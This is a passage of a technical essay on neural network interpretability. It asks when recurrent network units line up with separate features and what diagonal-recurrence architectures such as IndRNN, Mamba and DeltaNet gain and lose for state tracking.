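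Suppose first that all four combinations of extreme values, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), occur equally often. At (−1, −1) the first mixed unit is −1.41 + b, so b must be 1.41. The second mixed unit needs the same constant at (−1, 1). The squared constants add up to 4, compared with 2 for the separate units.

Now suppose the variables are never extreme together, and only (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) occur. A mixed unit never falls below −0.71 + b, so b can be 0.71 and the squared constants add up to 1. The separate units still need constants of 1, because each variable still reaches −1 by itself. Adding the variances gives the full cost:

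| Combinations that occur | Average squared activity, separate units | Average squared activity, mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Both variables extreme together | 4 | 6 |
| Only one variable extreme at a time | 3 | 2 |

If negative values were allowed, both constants could be zero, and the two versions would incur the same penalty. A penalty on activity alone therefore can't favour one set of axes, which is consistent with the tanh networks of Driscoll and colleagues. Large constants would incur no penalty if activity weren't penalized. If weights weren't penalized, the network could shrink all its activity and compensate with large output weights.

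Whittington and colleagues prove that if the variables are independent and have the same symmetric range and variance, the most efficient non-negative linear code gives each unit at most one variable. Independent variables eventually reach their extremes at the same time, so a unit that mixes them always needs a larger constant to stay non-negative. A second theorem covers networks that receive only scrambled combinations of the variables. The published version omitted necessary assumptions. The corrected version requires, among other things, that the units be linear functions of the variables and that the squared output weights have a fixed sum.

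Linear networks trained on scrambled combinations of six independent variables separated the variables into different units when all the constraints were applied. Removing any one constraint left the variables mixed together in the units, and a penalty that only encouraged sparse activity did not separate them.

### The range of the variables

Real variables are rarely independent, but *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that they don't have to be for training to line them up with units. In the first case above, suppose that s₁ and s₂ agree in 99 samples out of 100. All four combinations still occur, so the constants don't change. Turning the axes doesn't change the total variance, so the costs are still 4 and 6. Whether the variables line up with units depends on which combinations are possible, however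 rare they are.

For two variables, their exact condition is that

```
(min of w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2)² + 2 w_1 w_2 · mean(s_1 s_2)  >  (w_1 min s_1)² + (w_2 min s_2)²
```

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. The minima are over the samples. Each variable must average zero, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. If the inequality holds for all such weights, the cheapest code gives every unit at most one variable. If it fails for any of them, some units in the cheapest code are mixed. The condition always holds when the samples include every combination of extreme values.

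Dorrell and colleagues confirmed that the most efficient code can depend on a single sample by building a dataset in which removing one sample changed that code from separate to mixed. They acknowledge that this sensitivity depends on requiring the network to reproduce its variables perfectly. When they allowed some error, very improbable samples no longer affected the most efficient code.

In the invented network from the first section, one unit tracked chatty wording and the other tracked open quotations. If that network had trained only on the novels, where the two properties always coincide, we would have no reason under this theory to expect separate units. We would expect them only if the training text also included formal quotations and chatty narration. These could be uncommon, so whether a unit means "quotation" may depend on a few unusual passages.

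### The range argument in recurrent networks

Dorrell and colleagues first tested the argument on linear recurrent networks that had to produce two waves of different frequencies. Linear networks normally have no preferred axes, but training required these networks to keep each unit's activity non-negative and penalized both activity and weights.

If the second wave has twice the frequency of the first, the waves are cos t and cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1. Whenever the first wave is at 1 or −1, the second is at 1, so the combinations (1, −1) and (−1, −1) never occur, and the optimal network mixes the two waves in its units. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination, and the optimal network represents them in separate units. Other ratios, such as 3 to 2, miss many combinations, but the waves come close enough to the four extreme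 combinations (±1, ±1) that separate units are still optimal. The researchers prove the first two results and support the third with experiments and a proof for limited cases.

ReLU networks followed the same rule in a harder version of the task, where they received pulses at two frequencies and had to produce waves at their difference and sum. Whether the units separated depended on the two output frequencies.

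In another experiment, Dorrell and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce the hidden states of randomly weighted tanh networks. They chose the tanh networks' inputs to make the states more dependent on each other, either keeping or removing the states' extreme combinations. The ReLU networks' units stayed largely separate as long as the extreme combinations remained, and became mixed when they disappeared. Making the extreme combinations rarer also mixed the units, but more slowly.

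The most lifelike test used linear networks that moved through rooms and had to output both their position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was in one of two fixed places, and in the others it could be anywhere. Position and reward stayed in separate units as the share of rooms with fixed reward places grew, even though the two became strongly related. Units mixed them only when every room had fixed reward places.

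All these experiments include both biological constraints, and most require the network to output the variables in question. They show that the constraints and the data can determine whether different units represent different variables. A language model trained only to predict the next word has no output for grammatical number, and its units may be free to take negative values, so the theory applies to it only loosely.

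### The optimiser

The rule that updates the weights can also make training favour the unit axes. Ordinary gradient descent changes all the weights in proportion to the gradient, while the optimiser Adam rescales the change to each weight separately, so its step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Gradient descent moves along the line through (3, 1) whichever axes we use. Adam's first step has the same size for every weight, so it moves along (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient's coordinates become 2.83 and −1.41, and Adam moves equally far along each new axis, which is a step along (1, 0) in the original coordinates.

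Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for this effect in a transformer with 200 million parameters. The *residual stream* is a vector that each layer reads from and adds to through full matrices, so in theory its axes are as arbitrary as those of a linear recurrent network. Yet in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached magnitudes above 6.

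*Kurtosis* is high when a few of a vector's values are far larger than the rest. The coordinates of a randomly chosen direction have a kurtosis of about 3, while a vector with only one nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 would have a kurtosis close to 1,280. The residual stream's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

The researchers then ruled out other explanations. Replacing the transformer's normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike did not remove the large coordinates. Rotating the trained model's residual stream, and its weights to match, hardly changed its predictions, so rounding errors did not explain the large coordinates. The researchers also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It learned equally well, but the large coordinates now appeared on the layers' axes instead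 of the residual stream's. Adam was the most likely remaining explanation, though the researchers concluded this only tentatively.

A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, proposes a more direct comparison. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it and then undo the rotation, gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

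Some of this carries over to recurrent networks. If a linear recurrent network starts from normally distributed random weights, every rotation of its starting point is equally likely, and rotating the starting point rotates the result of gradient descent in the same way. Penalties on squared weights and squared activity don't change this, so no axis has an advantage on average. Adam removes that guarantee because it rescales the update to each entry of V separately.

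But Adam alone does not seem to be enough. Driscoll and colleagues used it for all their networks, yet the motifs in their tanh networks did not line up with units. Also, the transformer study concerns unusually large values, and a coordinate can be large without tracking any describable property.

### Whether separate training runs agree

We shouldn't expect two networks trained on the same task from different random weights to use the same unit for the same feature, because the order of the units is arbitrary. The sign of each unit is also arbitrary in tanh networks and LSTMs. It is more useful to ask whether each network has *some* unit for the feature. Most comparisons of trained networks don't test this, because they ignore much more than differences in unit order.

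In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They combined four kinds of network, including LSTMs and GRUs, with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each combination from 30 random starts. They compared hidden states by finding the linear combinations of units in one network that correlated best with linear combinations of units in another. By this measure, networks resembled others of the same kind or with the same activation function. Some trained networks were more similar to untrained networks of their own kind than to trained networks of another kind.

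Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared the networks' fixed points. A network that remembers three switches needs eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of settings, and less stable points between them route its activity from one to another. They drew these points as a graph, with links for the probability of moving between them. The graphs were very similar across kinds of network, after they excluded the fewer than 10% of networks with an unusual number of fixed points.

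Neither comparison is evidence about units, because randomly rotating one network's hidden state would not change its best correlations with another network or its graph of fixed points. Tolmachev and Engel add that networks with the same graph can solve a task by different mechanisms and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They also note that the graphs of ReLU and tanh networks did differ on one of the 2019 study's tasks, in which the network had to add up the input selected by a cue.

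Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, came closer to the level of units. They trained 3,400 tanh networks on four tasks, with 50 random starts per setting and usually 128 units. They compared the networks' dynamics while allowing any rotation, and compared their recurrent weights while allowing only reordering:

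```
distance = min over reorderings P of ‖V_1 − P^T V_2 P‖
```

On harder tasks, separately trained networks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. Larger networks were more similar in both, after the researchers controlled for how strongly training reshaped the networks' features. Penalizing the absolute values of the weights, a penalty that depends on the choice of axes, also made networks more similar in both.

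The distance between weights probably overstates how much the networks differ, because it counts sign flips as differences. In the earlier weather network with tanh added, V has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it. Flipping the sign of unit 1 changes both off-diagonal entries to −0.4, and the network behaves identically if its other weights change to match. The two matrices are still 1.13 apart, while each is 0.91 from a matrix of zeros. The distance also grows when weights grow. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values, which they think explains part of the increase in distance.

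Even the dynamics can differ between networks trained on the same task. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of types. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network if earlier networks' activity could predict its own. The new solutions kept information in directions that changed over time instead of using fixed points for memory. Some performed better on difficult unfamiliar inputs, so the task doesn't always require the fixed points that ordinary training favours.

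Some groups of units recur across training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for one task, but the units behind one rhythm were relatively independent of the others in most training runs. Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of task phases across 48 combinations of settings, with three networks for each, but the groupings were on separate units only in networks with non-negative units.

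The best evidence about single units is that the number units, the sentiment unit and the Sokoban channels for planned moves, all described earlier, had counterparts in newly trained networks. But researchers were looking for features they had already found, so we can't infer from these results how often an ordinary unit has a counterpart in another network.

### Why mixed units remain common

Units with mixed selectivity, which respond to several properties of a task, are normal in networks that learn many related tasks. *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* describes such units in recurrent networks that follow written instructions. Unit 42 in one network prefers one stimulus direction when the instruction is to respond towards the stimulus, and the opposite direction when the instruction is to respond away from it. It does this even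 on a task left out of training.

That unit fails the stability test if we describe it by the stimulus. But reversing both the stimulus and the rule leaves the correct response unchanged, so the unit may track only the direction of the response. A unit can therefore look mixed because the researcher tested the wrong description.

A unit can also look mixed because the researcher has left out a variable. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded the position of only one object. When they analysed the units using only two of the objects' positions, the units for the third object appeared to respond to both of the others.

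Other units are mixed, and some computations need mixed units. Suppose two variables are each 1 or −1, and the network has to output 1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. If every unit depends on only one variable, any weighted sum of units has the form f(s₁) + g(s₂). Its values for the two equal pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to the same total as its values for the two unequal pairs. The correct outputs add up to 2 for the equal pairs and −2 for the unequal ones, so no such sum can produce them.

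Two mixed ReLU units solve the problem:

```
output = ReLU(s_1 + s_2) + ReLU(−s_1 − s_2) − 1
```

The output is 1 when the variables are equal and −1 when they differ. Mixing them without the nonlinearity wouldn't help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums still has the form f(s₁) + g(s₂). Dorrell and colleagues credit Rigotti and colleagues (2013) with the general argument that nonlinear mixed selectivity lets a linear readout compute complicated functions. In Dorrell and colleagues' own theory, mixing also saves energy when some extreme combinations of the variables never occur, even if the task needs no such function.

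In the feedforward networks of Whittington and colleagues, when the input was a nonlinear mixture of the variables, the early layers had mixed units and the later ones, closer to the output, had separate units. A simple recurrent network has only one hidden layer, which supplies both the current output and the material for the next update. A task with simple outputs and complicated updates may therefore favour separate units for the output and mixed units for the update. The brain's system for tracking position seems to contain both kinds. Some of its cells encode position alone, while others respond to position and velocity together. Dorrell and colleagues cite evidence that the cells responding to both carry out the updates as the animal moves.

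## Architectures that keep units separate, and what they give up

If every off-diagonal entry of V is zero, no unit's previous value can reach another unit in the same layer. Several researchers have built networks this way, partly to make the units easier to understand and partly to make the networks faster. However, a layer with diagonal recurrence can't do everything that a layer with mixing can.

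### The T-RNN

The T-RNN is the design that Balduzzi and Ghifary proposed after arguing that mixing leads to incoherent features. Its update is

```
z_t = W x_t
f_t = σ(V x_t + b)
h_t = f_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + (1 − f_t) ⊙ z_t
```

V now multiplies the current input instead of the old hidden state, and σ is the logistic function. Each unit has a feature value z and a forget gate f, and its new value is an average of its old value and z.

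Balduzzi and Ghifary prove that each unit in a T-RNN always holds a weighted average of its own feature values so far, with weights that depend on the inputs. For example, suppose a unit's feature values are 8, 4 and 0, and its forget gates are 0, 0.75 and 0.5. The unit's value is 8 after the first input, 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 after the second, and 3.5 after the third. That last value is the average of the three feature values with weights of 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5.

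The unit therefore measures the same feature of every input, however old. But training determines the feature, which could be a set of unrelated characters. An average also never exceeds the largest value in it, so a T-RNN unit can't count open brackets by adding 1 for each.

Balduzzi and Ghifary changed the LSTM and the GRU in a similar way, replacing the old hidden state in the gates with the previous input. They compared how well the networks predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. They trained each network once, except the standard medium LSTM, whose score comes from earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues. The table gives perplexity on test text, which is roughly the number of words the network treats as likely to come next, so lower is better.

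| Network | Standard version | Version without mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, small | 432.0 | 169.3 |
| LSTM, small | 117.3 | 200.4 |
| GRU, small | 173.3 | 195.8 |
| LSTM, medium, with dropout | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| GRU, medium, with dropout | 93.4 | 113.9 |

The small LSTM without mixing fitted its training text better than the standard one but did much worse on new text. With dropout to limit this overfitting, the medium LSTM without mixing matched Zaremba and colleagues' score. Next-word prediction on this collection apparently doesn't need mixing within a layer, at least in an LSTM of that size.

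### One film review and one neuron

*Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bradbury, Merity and colleagues, 2016) introduces the QRNN, which uses the T-RNN's averaging step and has versions with more gates. The gates and candidate values depend on a short window of recent inputs, such as the last two words, and not on the previous hidden state. A four-layer QRNN classified 91.4% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 90.9% for a similar LSTM, and trained about three times as fast.

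Bradbury and colleagues say that the QRNN's elementwise recurrence makes changes in its hidden state visible and interpretable. Their evidence is a picture of the last layer's units during one film review. The review begins with praise, but most of the units reset at "not exactly a bad story", soon after a complaint about the plot. They recover about 40 words later, when the reviewer recommends the film to everyone.

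The picture shows that the layer follows the review's tone, but not that different units mean different things. If most units reset together, they may all carry the same signal. An LSTM's units might also have reset at the same words, but there is no matching picture to compare.

The independently recurrent neural network, or IndRNN, comes with better evidence. In its update, which Li, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)*, each unit has a single recurrent weight:

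```
h_t = σ(W x_t + u ⊙ h_{t-1} + b)
```

Here u is a vector, and σ is usually ReLU. A unit's recurrent weight limits how long it can retain information. As long as ReLU passes the value unchanged, a weight of 0.99 keeps 37% of it after 100 steps, and a weight of 0.5 keeps about 0.1% after ten. *Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the recurrent weights to see how much memory a trained network has, though the weights don't show what information the units store.

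Li and colleagues tested the network on the adding problem. The network reads a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, two of which carry a marker, and has to output the sum of those two. A pair of units can solve it:

```
layer 1:  p = ReLU(number + marker − 1)
layer 2:  s = ReLU(old s + p)
```

The marker is 1 for the two marked numbers and 0 for the rest. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.6 and 0.2 are marked, then p is 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.2 in turn, and s is 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8.

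The trained network had two layers of 128 units and read lists of 5,000 numbers. On one list, units in the first layer responded mainly to the marked numbers, and one unit in the second layer appeared to add them up. The network still solved the problem after Li and colleagues deleted the other 127 units of the second layer and retrained only the output, which then had one weight and one constant.

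This shows that the unit holds the whole sum. The design didn't guarantee that, because several units could each have added up part of it. Deleting the other units was a clean test because none of them could affect the one that remained. In a simple network with mixing, the deletion would have changed the remaining unit's values. However, this task's answer is a single number, so the result doesn't show that IndRNN units are as easy to label when a network has to remember many things.

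IndRNNs can predict text well. An 11-layer IndRNN reached 1.19 bits per character on the Penn Treebank (lower is better). The LSTMs that Li and colleagues list for comparison range from 1.36 for a plain one to 1.19 for the most elaborate.

### Stacking layers mixes the units again

All these networks have several layers, and each layer receives the output of the one below through a full matrix. So a unit in the second layer depends on the memories of all the units in the first.

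Li and colleagues show that, without the nonlinearity, two IndRNN layers can mix units enough to reproduce a simple network with any diagonalisable V. The first layer multiplies each unit by its own constant at every step, and the second changes the basis.

For example, in the diagonal form of the earlier weather network, one unit keeps 90% of its value at each step and the other keeps 10%. After one report of rain, they hold (0.71, 0.71), then (0.64, 0.07), then (0.57, 0.01). Suppose a second layer, with no memory of its own, computes 0.71 times their sum and 0.71 times their difference. Its units hold (1, 0), then (0.5, 0.4), then (0.41, 0.40), the same values as in the original network with mixing. After two steps, neither second-layer unit distinguishes rain from wind, although no unit in either layer feeds into another unit of the same layer.

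The guarantee that each unit has its own memory applies to the unit's relation to the layer immediately below. We can therefore learn which feature of the text a first-layer unit follows, but for a unit in a higher layer, we learn only that it follows one combination of units in the layer below.

### Full mixing without a nonlinearity

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, also set out to build a network that people can understand, but they kept the mixing and removed the nonlinearity. Their network, ISAN, has a separate matrix and a separate vector of constants for each possible input character:

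```
h_t = W_x h_{t-1} + b_x        (x is the character at step t)
```

Each character adds its own vector to the hidden state, and the matrices of later characters transform that vector. The hidden state is exactly the sum of these transformed vectors and the transformed starting state. The network's score for each possible next character is a similar sum, so researchers can calculate how much any earlier character contributed to it. A character's contribution depends on the characters after it but not on those before it.

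For example, after reading "annual reve", the network predicts "n", as in "revenue". The contributions from "reve" alone favour "r", as in "reverse", but adding the contributions from "annual" makes "n" the top prediction. For an LSTM, there is no single correct way to divide a score among the earlier characters, because the characters affect each other's contributions.

ISAN predicted text about as well as an LSTM on one dataset and worse on another. On Text8, which is Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space, ISAN reached 1.58 bits per character with up to 1.28 million parameters, and the LSTM reached 1.59. With only 80,000 parameters, ISAN did worse, at 1.92 against 1.85. On the Billion Word Benchmark, which includes capitals, punctuation and other symbols, the best LSTM reached 1.1 bits per character with 44 million parameters. ISAN reached 1.4 with 18 million, and enlarging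 it to 41 million improved this only to 1.36. This is partly because ISAN needs a separate matrix for every symbol. The LSTM also did better than ISAN when the researchers treated each pair of Text8 characters as one symbol.

None of this makes ISAN's units meaningful, because a linear network has no preferred axes. Foerster and colleagues trained an ISAN with 35 units to track how deeply two kinds of brackets were nested, up to a depth of five. The trained units were hard to interpret, but after a suitable change of basis, each important coordinate had an exact meaning, such as "the square brackets are three deep". The current depth of each kind of bracket appeared as a single 1 in a row of zeros, and the 1 moved one place along when a bracket opened and back when one closed. Eleven of the 35 dimensions had no noticeable effect.

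### Three cups and a ball

Moving a 1 from place to place is also a good way to follow a ball under one of three cups. The cups are numbered by their places on the table, so "swap 1 and 2" always exchanges the two cups on the left. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves it to cup 3. In the reverse order, the first swap leaves the ball where it is and the second moves it to cup 2.

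An ISAN can do this with three units, no added constants, and one matrix per swap:

```
swap 1 and 2:  | 0  1  0 |      swap 2 and 3:  | 1  0  0 |
               | 1  0  0 |                     | 0  0  1 |
               | 0  0  1 |                     | 0  1  0 |
```

The state starts at (1, 0, 0). The first order of swaps gives (0, 1, 0) and then (0, 0, 1), while the reverse order gives (1, 0, 0) and then (0, 1, 0). A swap can move the ball only because these matrices mix units. Yet unit 2 means "the ball is under cup 2" at every step of every sequence of swaps.

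A simple ReLU network with one fixed V can do the same with nine units, one for each combination of the ball's place and the latest swap. Each unit sums the previous values of the units for places from which its swap would bring the ball to its own place, adds 1 if its swap has just happened, and subtracts 1. After ReLU, only the unit that matches both the latest swap and the ball's new place has the value 1, and the rest are 0. Although this network also mixes its units thoroughly, a researcher could label all nine.

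Diagonal matrices can't represent the swaps directly, because multiplying a unit by one number and then another gives the same result in either order. If swaps only multiplied each unit by a number, both orders would lead to the same state, and the network would give the same answer for cup 2 as for cup 3.

### What the added term can and can't do

Most diagonal networks also add a number to each unit, so the order of the inputs can matter. Suppose a unit changes from h to −h when cups 1 and 2 swap, and from h to 2 − h when cups 2 and 3 swap. If it starts at 0.5, swapping cups 1 and 2 first gives −0.5 and then 2.5, while swapping cups 2 and 3 first gives 1.5 and then −1.5.

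This unit also records the arrangement of all three cups. Dividing its value by 6 leaves a different remainder for each of the six possible arrangements, from 0.5 to 5.5. But each time the two swaps happen in the first order, the unit's value rises by 2. After three such pairs, the cups are back where they started, but the value is 6 higher. If the swaps continue in this order, the value grows without limit, and a computer that stores a fixed number of digits eventually loses the remainder.

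Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, prove that no single diagonal layer can avoid this. They study *state-space models*, a family of recurrent networks with the update

```
h_t = A(x_t) h_{t-1} + b(x_t)
```

in which the old state goes through no nonlinearity. Because two such updates in a row combine into one of the same form, a computer can process many steps in parallel, especially if A is diagonal. Mamba, a well-known design for language models, has a diagonal A.

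The proof allows units to hold complex numbers, so multiplication can rotate a value as well as stretch it. It also allows any functions for A, b and the readout. Each input makes a unit's value shrink towards a point, stretch away from one, shift by a constant or rotate around a centre. Shakerinava and colleagues show that if an input makes a unit's value shrink, stretch or shift, the network could do the task equally well with that unit held constant. The remaining units only rotate. If a unit's value rotated around two different centres, some sequence of inputs would produce a net shift, and repeating that sequence would drive the value to infinity. Changing h to −h and changing it to 2 − h are half-turns around 0 and 1, which is why the unit in the example grows. All of a unit's rotations must therefore share one centre, and rotations around one centre have the same effect in any order.

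A single diagonal layer that stores values to a fixed number of digits can track a set of reversible changes exactly only if their order never affects the result. It can track a light switch or the hour on a clock, but not the positions of three cups as they are swapped.

### Two diagonal layers

Two diagonal layers can follow the ball. The first layer has a unit that starts at 1 and changes sign at every swap, so it records whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The second has one complex unit, which holds an angle. In this variant of Shakerinava and colleagues' construction, swapping 2 and 3 leaves the angle unchanged, swapping 1 and 2 turns it by 120 degrees, and swapping 1 and 3 turns it by 240 degrees. The turn is forwards if the first layer's new value is 1 and backwards if it is −1.

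| Swaps so far | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Ball under |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0° | cup 1 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 240° | cup 2 |
| 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 | 1 | 240° | cup 3 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0° | cup 1 |
| 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 | 1 | 120° | cup 2 |

Only the first layer's unit has a simple meaning. In the second layer, an angle of 240 degrees means the ball is under cup 3 after an even number of swaps and under cup 2 after an odd number. No single unit gives the ball's position, although the two layers together always determine it. For this task, the network that mixes its units within a layer is easier to interpret than the one that keeps them separate.

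The two-layer solution is also hard to learn through ordinary training. Shakerinava and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 rearrangements of three objects and tested them on longer ones. None of the four diagonal designs, including Mamba, reached 90% accuracy on 100 rearrangements, even with two layers. A one-layer recurrent network that mixes its units and applies a nonlinearity was still above 90% at 1,000. When the researchers initialized one of the diagonal designs close to the handmade solution, it learned the task and handled sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

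### Five cups

Adding layers lets a diagonal network track more kinds of changes, but not all of them. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that k layers can track a set of reversible changes if and only if the set breaks down into k stages, within each of which order doesn't matter. The rearrangements of three cups break down into two stages, so tracking them takes two layers. The rearrangements of five cups don't break down this way, so no number of diagonal layers can track them at finite precision.

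Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) had reached a related limit in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. They prove that Mamba and its predecessor S4 can't track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps, under three conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed as the sequence grows.
- The number of digits in each value grows no faster than the logarithm of the sequence's length.
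- Two classes of computation, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, as most experts believe but nobody has proved.

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the input is, with the number of components growing at most polynomially with input length. Multiplying a long list of diagonal matrices is in TC⁰ because it only requires multiplying ordinary numbers. Raising one fixed matrix to a high power, as S4 does, is also in TC⁰. Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so it lies outside TC⁰ if the two classes differ.

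The theorem isn't limited to models that keep units separate. It also covers S4, whose matrix need not be diagonal, because using the same matrix at every step is also too restrictive. The theorem doesn't apply to the three-cup problem, which is in TC⁰. The obstacle there is the result about single diagonal layers.

Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on a 60-element subset of the rearrangements of five objects. Mamba and S4 needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while a simple recurrent network and a modified S4 whose matrix depends on the input each needed only one. The modified S4 is in effect an ISAN, since it has a different full matrix for every input symbol. To prove that it can follow any system with finitely many states, Merrill and colleagues give each state its own entry of the hidden vector. This is the same construction as in the three-cup example, where the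 units mix but each has one clear meaning.

### Units that depend only on earlier units

A designer can also put the units in order and let each one take input only from itself and the units before it, rather than removing all connections between units. V then has zeros on one side of the diagonal. Such a network is called a *cascade*, and a stack of layers with diagonal recurrence is also one.

Knorozova and Ronca (2023) show in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* that cascades of tanh units in which each unit has a positive weight to itself can recognise the *star-free* regular languages and no other regular languages. A *regular language* is a set of sequences that a machine with finitely many states can tell apart from all others. It is star-free if the machine never has to cycle through its states as the same input repeats.

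For example, one tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 can track whether a quotation is open if the opening and closing marks are different characters, because it holds either of two values until a strong input flips it. If both marks are the same character, the network has to track whether the number so far is odd. On a long run of identical marks, the correct answer alternates, but a tanh unit with a positive self-weight settles to a steady value when its input stays the same. The proof extends this to whole cascades, so a cascade of this kind cannot handle straight quotation marks in arbitrarily long texts, though it can handle curly ones.

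Fully connected tanh networks can recognise every regular language. According to Knorozova and Ronca, they can do so with units that each store one bit, which other units switch on or off. Connections in both directions therefore add computing power without requiring complicated units.

Knorozova and Ronca (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity*, show that each unit in these positive-weight cascades is equivalent to a machine with three states, provided some input can occur any number of times without affecting the output. A unit's behavior is therefore simple to describe, but the description doesn't tell us what the unit stands for, because the signals that move it between states may depend on every earlier unit in a complicated way.

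### Letting a unit change sign

Mamba, the T-RNN and the QRNN also fail to track straight quotation marks. At each step these networks multiply a unit's old value by a number between 0 and 1, so on a run of identical inputs the unit can settle or keep growing but can't alternate. Sarrof and colleagues proved this limit for diagonal networks. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that any linear recurrent network that stores numbers to a fixed number of digits fails in the same way if its matrices have only non-negative real eigenvalues.

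A simple remedy is to allow negative multipliers. If each quotation mark multiplies a unit by −1 and adds 1, a unit that starts at 0 alternates between 1 and 0, and a value of 1 means that a quotation is open. Grazzi and colleagues changed Mamba so that its multipliers range from −1 to 1. They tested it on *parity*, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, Mamba's score rose from 0 to 1, including on sequences over six times as long as those in training.

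A unit needs a complex multiplier to follow a cycle of three. If each step multiplies it by the same real number, even a negative one, it can return to its starting value after three steps only if it never changed. A complex multiplier can instead turn it by 120 degrees at each step. But a complex unit is a pair of real numbers, and this turn mixes them, so a "diagonal" network with complex units already allows some mixing.

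To follow the cups in one layer, the network needs matrices that aren't diagonal. DeltaNet, another design for language models, uses

```
A = I − β k k^T
```

where I leaves the state unchanged, k is a vector of length 1, and both k and β depend on the input. Let k be (0.71, −0.71, 0). If β is 2, then A is exactly the matrix that swaps cups 1 and 2. If β is 1, which is the highest value the original DeltaNet allows, A turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the network no longer knows which of the two cups hides the ball.

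Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range of β in DeltaNet and tested the model on tracking swaps among five objects. The extended model learned the task completely with one layer, while the original with five layers handled sequences only slightly longer than those in training. Mamba did poorly with or without negative multipliers, as expected of a diagonal network. The extended DeltaNet had more trouble when a single input rearranged three objects, because that takes two swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) addresses this by multiplying several of DeltaNet's matrices at each step, which makes each update take more computation.

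These changes did little harm to ordinary language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues trained versions of DeltaNet with up to 1.3 billion parameters and of Mamba with 370 million. With the wider range, the models predicted general text about as well as before, and DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics better. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) focuses on DeltaNet and attributes its ability to track parity and rearrangements to the wider range.

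### Single entries in Mamba and DeltaNet

The update rules show what one entry of the state can mean in these models. In Mamba, each incoming feature has its own row of entries. In the form that Grazzi and colleagues give, entry i in the row for feature j follows

```
new value = decay × old value + k_i × Δ_j × x_j
```

Here x_j is the feature's current value. The decay lies between 0 and 1 and, like k_i and Δ_j, depends on the current input. Each entry is therefore a fading total of one feature, and no other entry's previous value contributes to it.

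Keeping entries separate makes each entry's history easy to trace, but it doesn't explain the feature that feeds the entry. In all but the lowest layer, that feature comes from the layers below, which have already combined many others. The layer also reads out a weighted sum of the whole row of entries, with weights that change from word to word. An entry can therefore hold a large value that has almost no effect on the output at that moment, so a researcher who finds that an entry follows some property still has to test whether the model uses it.

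DeltaNet doesn't keep even this separation. If we apply the same rotation to its state, every k, and the vectors that read the state, the update keeps its form and the outputs don't change. Only the way the model computes those vectors could make some axes special. A DeltaNet that follows the ball perfectly could store "the ball is under cup 2" in one entry or along a direction that runs through all of them. Diagonal recurrence rules out such rotations, except among units that always decay at the same rate, but one diagonal layer can't follow the ball. The simple ReLU network with nine units can follow it in a single layer, and its nonlinearity keeps the unit axes distinct.
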